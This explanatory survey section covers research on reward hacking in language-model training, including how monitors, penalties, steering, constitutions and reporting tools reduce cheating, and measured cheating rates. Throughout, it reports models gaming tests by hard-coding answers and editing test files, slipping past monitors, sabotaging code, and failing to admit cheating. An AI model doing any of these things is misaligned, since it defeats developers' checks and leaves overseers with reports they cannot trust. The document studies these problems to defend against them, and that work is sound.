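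### When a penalty stops paying off

Let d be the share of cheats that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts it flags by mistake, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. Let w be the size of the penalty as a multiple of the 3.0 for a correct solution. If all code compiles and every cheat passes, the expected rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3wd

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3wf.

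Honest work therefore earns more on average when

w(d − f) > 1 − s.

The difference d − f is Youden's J, the statistic that Zarov and colleagues used to correct their rewards. With no false alarms and w = 1, the condition gives the 80% threshold from the constructed example in the previous section.

The honest solve rate was about 35% when cheating usually took hold. The table applies the formula to that rate, with w = 1.

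| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Expected reward for cheating | Expected reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Wrong at random 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The second row uses Wong and colleagues' own figures. They describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but getting 1.25 requires penalising 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones.

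The judge rarely flags honest work, but it misses a third of the cheats, which is just enough to leave cheating more rewarding than honest work. The probe is much further from the threshold. The difficulty of the problems matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. If honest attempts solved only 20% of problems, even the monitor in the second row would leave cheating and honest work tied at 0.80. If they solved 49%, the judge's penalty would be large enough to remove the advantage of cheating.

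### What happened over ten seeds

With the fixed penalty, most of Wong and colleagues' runs ended in cheating, whichever monitor they used. The model trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before training but far fewer than a model trained without the hole. The model trained with the probe did slightly worse than before training.

A stronger judge, GLM 5.1, led to less cheating and a success rate of 19.4%. Accuracy measured before training was a poor way to choose between the two judges, since they were almost equally accurate on the labelled answers (85.2% for GLM 5.1 and 85.7% for Qwen3 235B). Simulated monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues infer that a monitor whose errors follow no pattern may be more useful than one that makes fewer errors.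 Training against a monitor can also make cheating harder to detect, so a fall in flagged attempts does not prove that the model cheats less.

Half-size penalties and monitors that rarely fired did not reduce cheating. Larger penalties worked better, as the formula predicts, but they could outweigh the reward for solving the problem. With a progressive probe penalty at double weight, the average deduction nearly equalled the reward for a correct solution, and in 40% of those runs the model stopped producing correct solutions.

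Screening has a different weakness, which is that the model is not penalised for cheats the monitor catches and still gets the full reward for those it misses. Screening with the judge brought no benefit, and even screening with perfect labels failed in four runs out of ten. The labels counted an attempt as a cheat only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. Attempts that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in the update, so the model continued to learn to replace it. Labelling every attempt that replaced the function, whether or not its solution was correct, would have covered those attempts too.

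The most effective probe was trained on answers from three earlier cheating runs in the same environment. It suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. Such a probe is useful when developers have found a hole but can't yet repair it. However, they need examples of the cheat to train the probe, and by then it is usually better to close the hole.

Making the problems easier reduced cheating even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the training problems at the start, six of ten runs ended in cheating instead of all ten. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but the delay before cheating took hold, about 70 steps on average, is much stronger evidence that easier problems helped. Doubling the length of the runs barely changed the result, so the easier problems did not merely postpone cheating.

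Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in two environments outside coding. In one, the model writes short biographies and the reward puts too much weight on the number of facts. Training without a monitor cut the share of claims supported by a reference text from 23% to 11%, because the model padded its answers with invented details. A stronger judge with a lower threshold, together with easier subjects, suppressed this behaviour, and the supported share reached 32%. Training with a balanced reward brought it to 49%, so the monitored run achieved only about a third of the improvement in accuracy that the better reward did.

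None of the interventions fully prevented cheating without reducing performance, and Wong and colleagues do not regard monitoring as a substitute for careful environment design. They tested only one small model, with holes they already knew about. In a large run, developers would also have to detect cheats that nobody has described to the monitor.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, suggests that cheating can do more damage than a wrong score, which gives developers a reason not to just discard the score and keep the model. The researchers started from a pretrained model that had not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. They taught it about ways to cheat, through either synthetic documents or the prompt, then used reinforcement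 learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to those cheats.

When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour elsewhere also changed. The researchers dated the start of cheating to the step where the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. From then on, its scores rose on all six of their tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want. For instance, the model cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code when working as a coding agent.

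Two comparisons suggest that learning to cheat caused the rise in scores. Scores did not rise in a run on the same environments with a penalty for cheating, so coding practice alone was not responsible. The synthetic documents also did not raise scores before reinforcement learning began.

MacDiarmid and colleagues report three mitigations. The first is to stop the model from cheating, as the defences in the earlier sections are meant to do. The second is to make later safety training more varied, because safety training on ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests but left the misalignment in agentic tasks. The third, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer generalises from cheating to other misconduct. Inoculation therefore limits the damage from a hole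 that developers have missed, but cheating can still inflate the score.

Later results differ on how general the effect is. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes training gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already trained as an assistant, with reinforcement learning in multi-turn coding environments where it could cheat. The model's cheating rate on the contest-problem version of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%, but severe misalignment stayed near zero. The environments came from a 2026 study by Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, whose title, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL-only setting*, states a similar result.

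Milder problems did appear after the same training. Models took harmful actions slightly more often in a test of agents under pressure. One model also lied more often about facts, but ordinary bug-fixing practice had a similar effect, so learned cheating may not be the cause.

The models' different starting points could explain the disagreement. Anthropic's researchers began with a model that had no assistant training and gave it information about cheating, whereas gpt-oss-20b already had a settled way of behaving. The models and environments also differed, so only an experiment that varied one of these factors at a time could identify the cause. The evidence on inoculation is mixed too. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Jose and Stastny found in 2026 that training on documents that present cheating as acceptable did not prevent misalignment once a model had learned to cheat. This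 method differs from telling the model in its prompt during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable.

### Training a character that objects to cheating

Another approach is to train the model to avoid cheating before it meets a faulty reward. The main experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution, a document of principles for its behaviour. One of its five rules was never to game an evaluation. The training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers that followed them, then 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

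Before any training that rewarded cheating, the rules made the models game simple written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting grateful phrases, less often than the original model did. The models still cheated about as often as the original model on the ImpossibleBench tasks based on real software projects.

When the researchers then trained these models in coding environments where cheating was possible, the models still learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, and rewarding the models for following it, did not reduce the cheating. Whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules also made little difference. On the written tasks, the models still cheated only about half as often as the original model, so the trained character persisted mainly where the new reward did not work against it.

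On the software-project tasks, monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheats than of the original model's. These models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to recognise. In September 2026, Colognese and Ward reported a more favourable result for models trained with a single anti-cheating trait, but warned that the remaining cheating could be harder to detect.

The experiment was a severe test because every coding environment allowed cheating. In a training run where most environments were sound, honest work would earn more of the reward, and the character might last longer.

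### Steering internal representations

Developers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench's contest problems in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They averaged the model's activations over passages where it decided to cheat, and separately over passages where it declined. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction v that points towards cheating.

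At each step of the model's reasoning, p measures how far the activations h extend in that direction. The simplest form of steering shifts the activations by a fixed amount every time. Activation capping acts only when p exceeds a threshold τ:

new h = h − max(0, p − τ) × v.

With a threshold of 5, for example, a value of 7 falls to 5 and a value of 3 does not change. Most of the model's reasoning therefore stays the same.

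| Method | Cheating on impossible tasks | Original tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Best fixed shift | 0% | 82% |
| Activation capping | 3% or less | No significant change |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | Not stated |

The best fixed shift used a direction that Meek and colleagues had optimised to make honest continuations more likely, rather than the simple difference between averages. Steering also reduced cheating on written tasks outside coding, after they adjusted the thresholds and, for the optimised directions, the examples.

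The written rules worked about as well as steering and are far easier to use. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect in long sessions, where the model's software may summarise or drop earlier text, and think steering would be more reliable there. They tested one model and built the steering directions from 24 training transcripts. They applied steering only to a finished model, so the results do not show whether it would still work if reinforcement learning kept rewarding the cheats.

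### A channel for reporting faulty tests

An agent that finds a broken test can often only fail or cheat. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a third option, a tool for reporting a problem with the task to an independent authority. Eight models each attempted the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests five times, giving 360 runs per setting. In two of the settings, a policy document in the workspace prohibited hard-coded answers and changes to the test files.

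| Setting | Hard-coded answers | Edited test files | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

A one-sentence rule in the prompt, tested separately, lowered the rate to 16.9%. The tool and the rule together eliminated cheating in six of the eight models, and the other two, both Gemini models, produced all 19 remaining cases. Fifteen of those cases involved edited test files, so read-only tests would have blocked most of them. Gomez counts such edits as cheating even when the submitted solution is correct.

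The combination had no detectable effect on cost or on the share of problems solved, which was 50.6% without it and 52.5% with it. The reports also raised the share of runs in which developers would learn of the fault, by about ten percentage points over monitoring alone.

These rates describe difficult conditions, since every problem had a fault and Gomez left out six other models that cheated too rarely at the start. There were only nine problems, so it is also uncertain how well the result applies to other faults. The similar option that Zhong and colleagues tested also helped some models far more than others.

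Gomez did not train any model with the tool. OpenAI proposed a version for training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its review named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns and suggested graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping. In that evaluation, tasks that no model had previously solved made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of what the agents discussed on a message board they improvised. A reward for reporting broken tasks would need its own check, because otherwise an agent could earn it by calling every hard task broken.

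### How often current models cheat

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, uses its CheatBench benchmark to measure how often models take shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% each for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

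AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found much lower rates in cybersecurity tasks where agents search simulated systems for hidden strings. It reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates for five of them.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
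| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, chance could account for the differences between the three GPT models.

Much of the gap between the two sets of rates probably comes from the tests, which offer different opportunities to cheat, give models different rules and count different actions as cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that rules such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour. Neither set therefore predicts how often a model will cheat in a particular developer's environment.

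Training also seems to contribute. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers coding and other tasks, finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit flaws in a task. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Claude models the lowest, matching the order in CheatBench. But the order can reverse in another setting, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate among the agents that Prasad and colleagues tested.

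Developers can't rely on agents to report these figures. Ghosh's agents admitted cheating when asked, but AISI found that the models it tested did not reliably do so.
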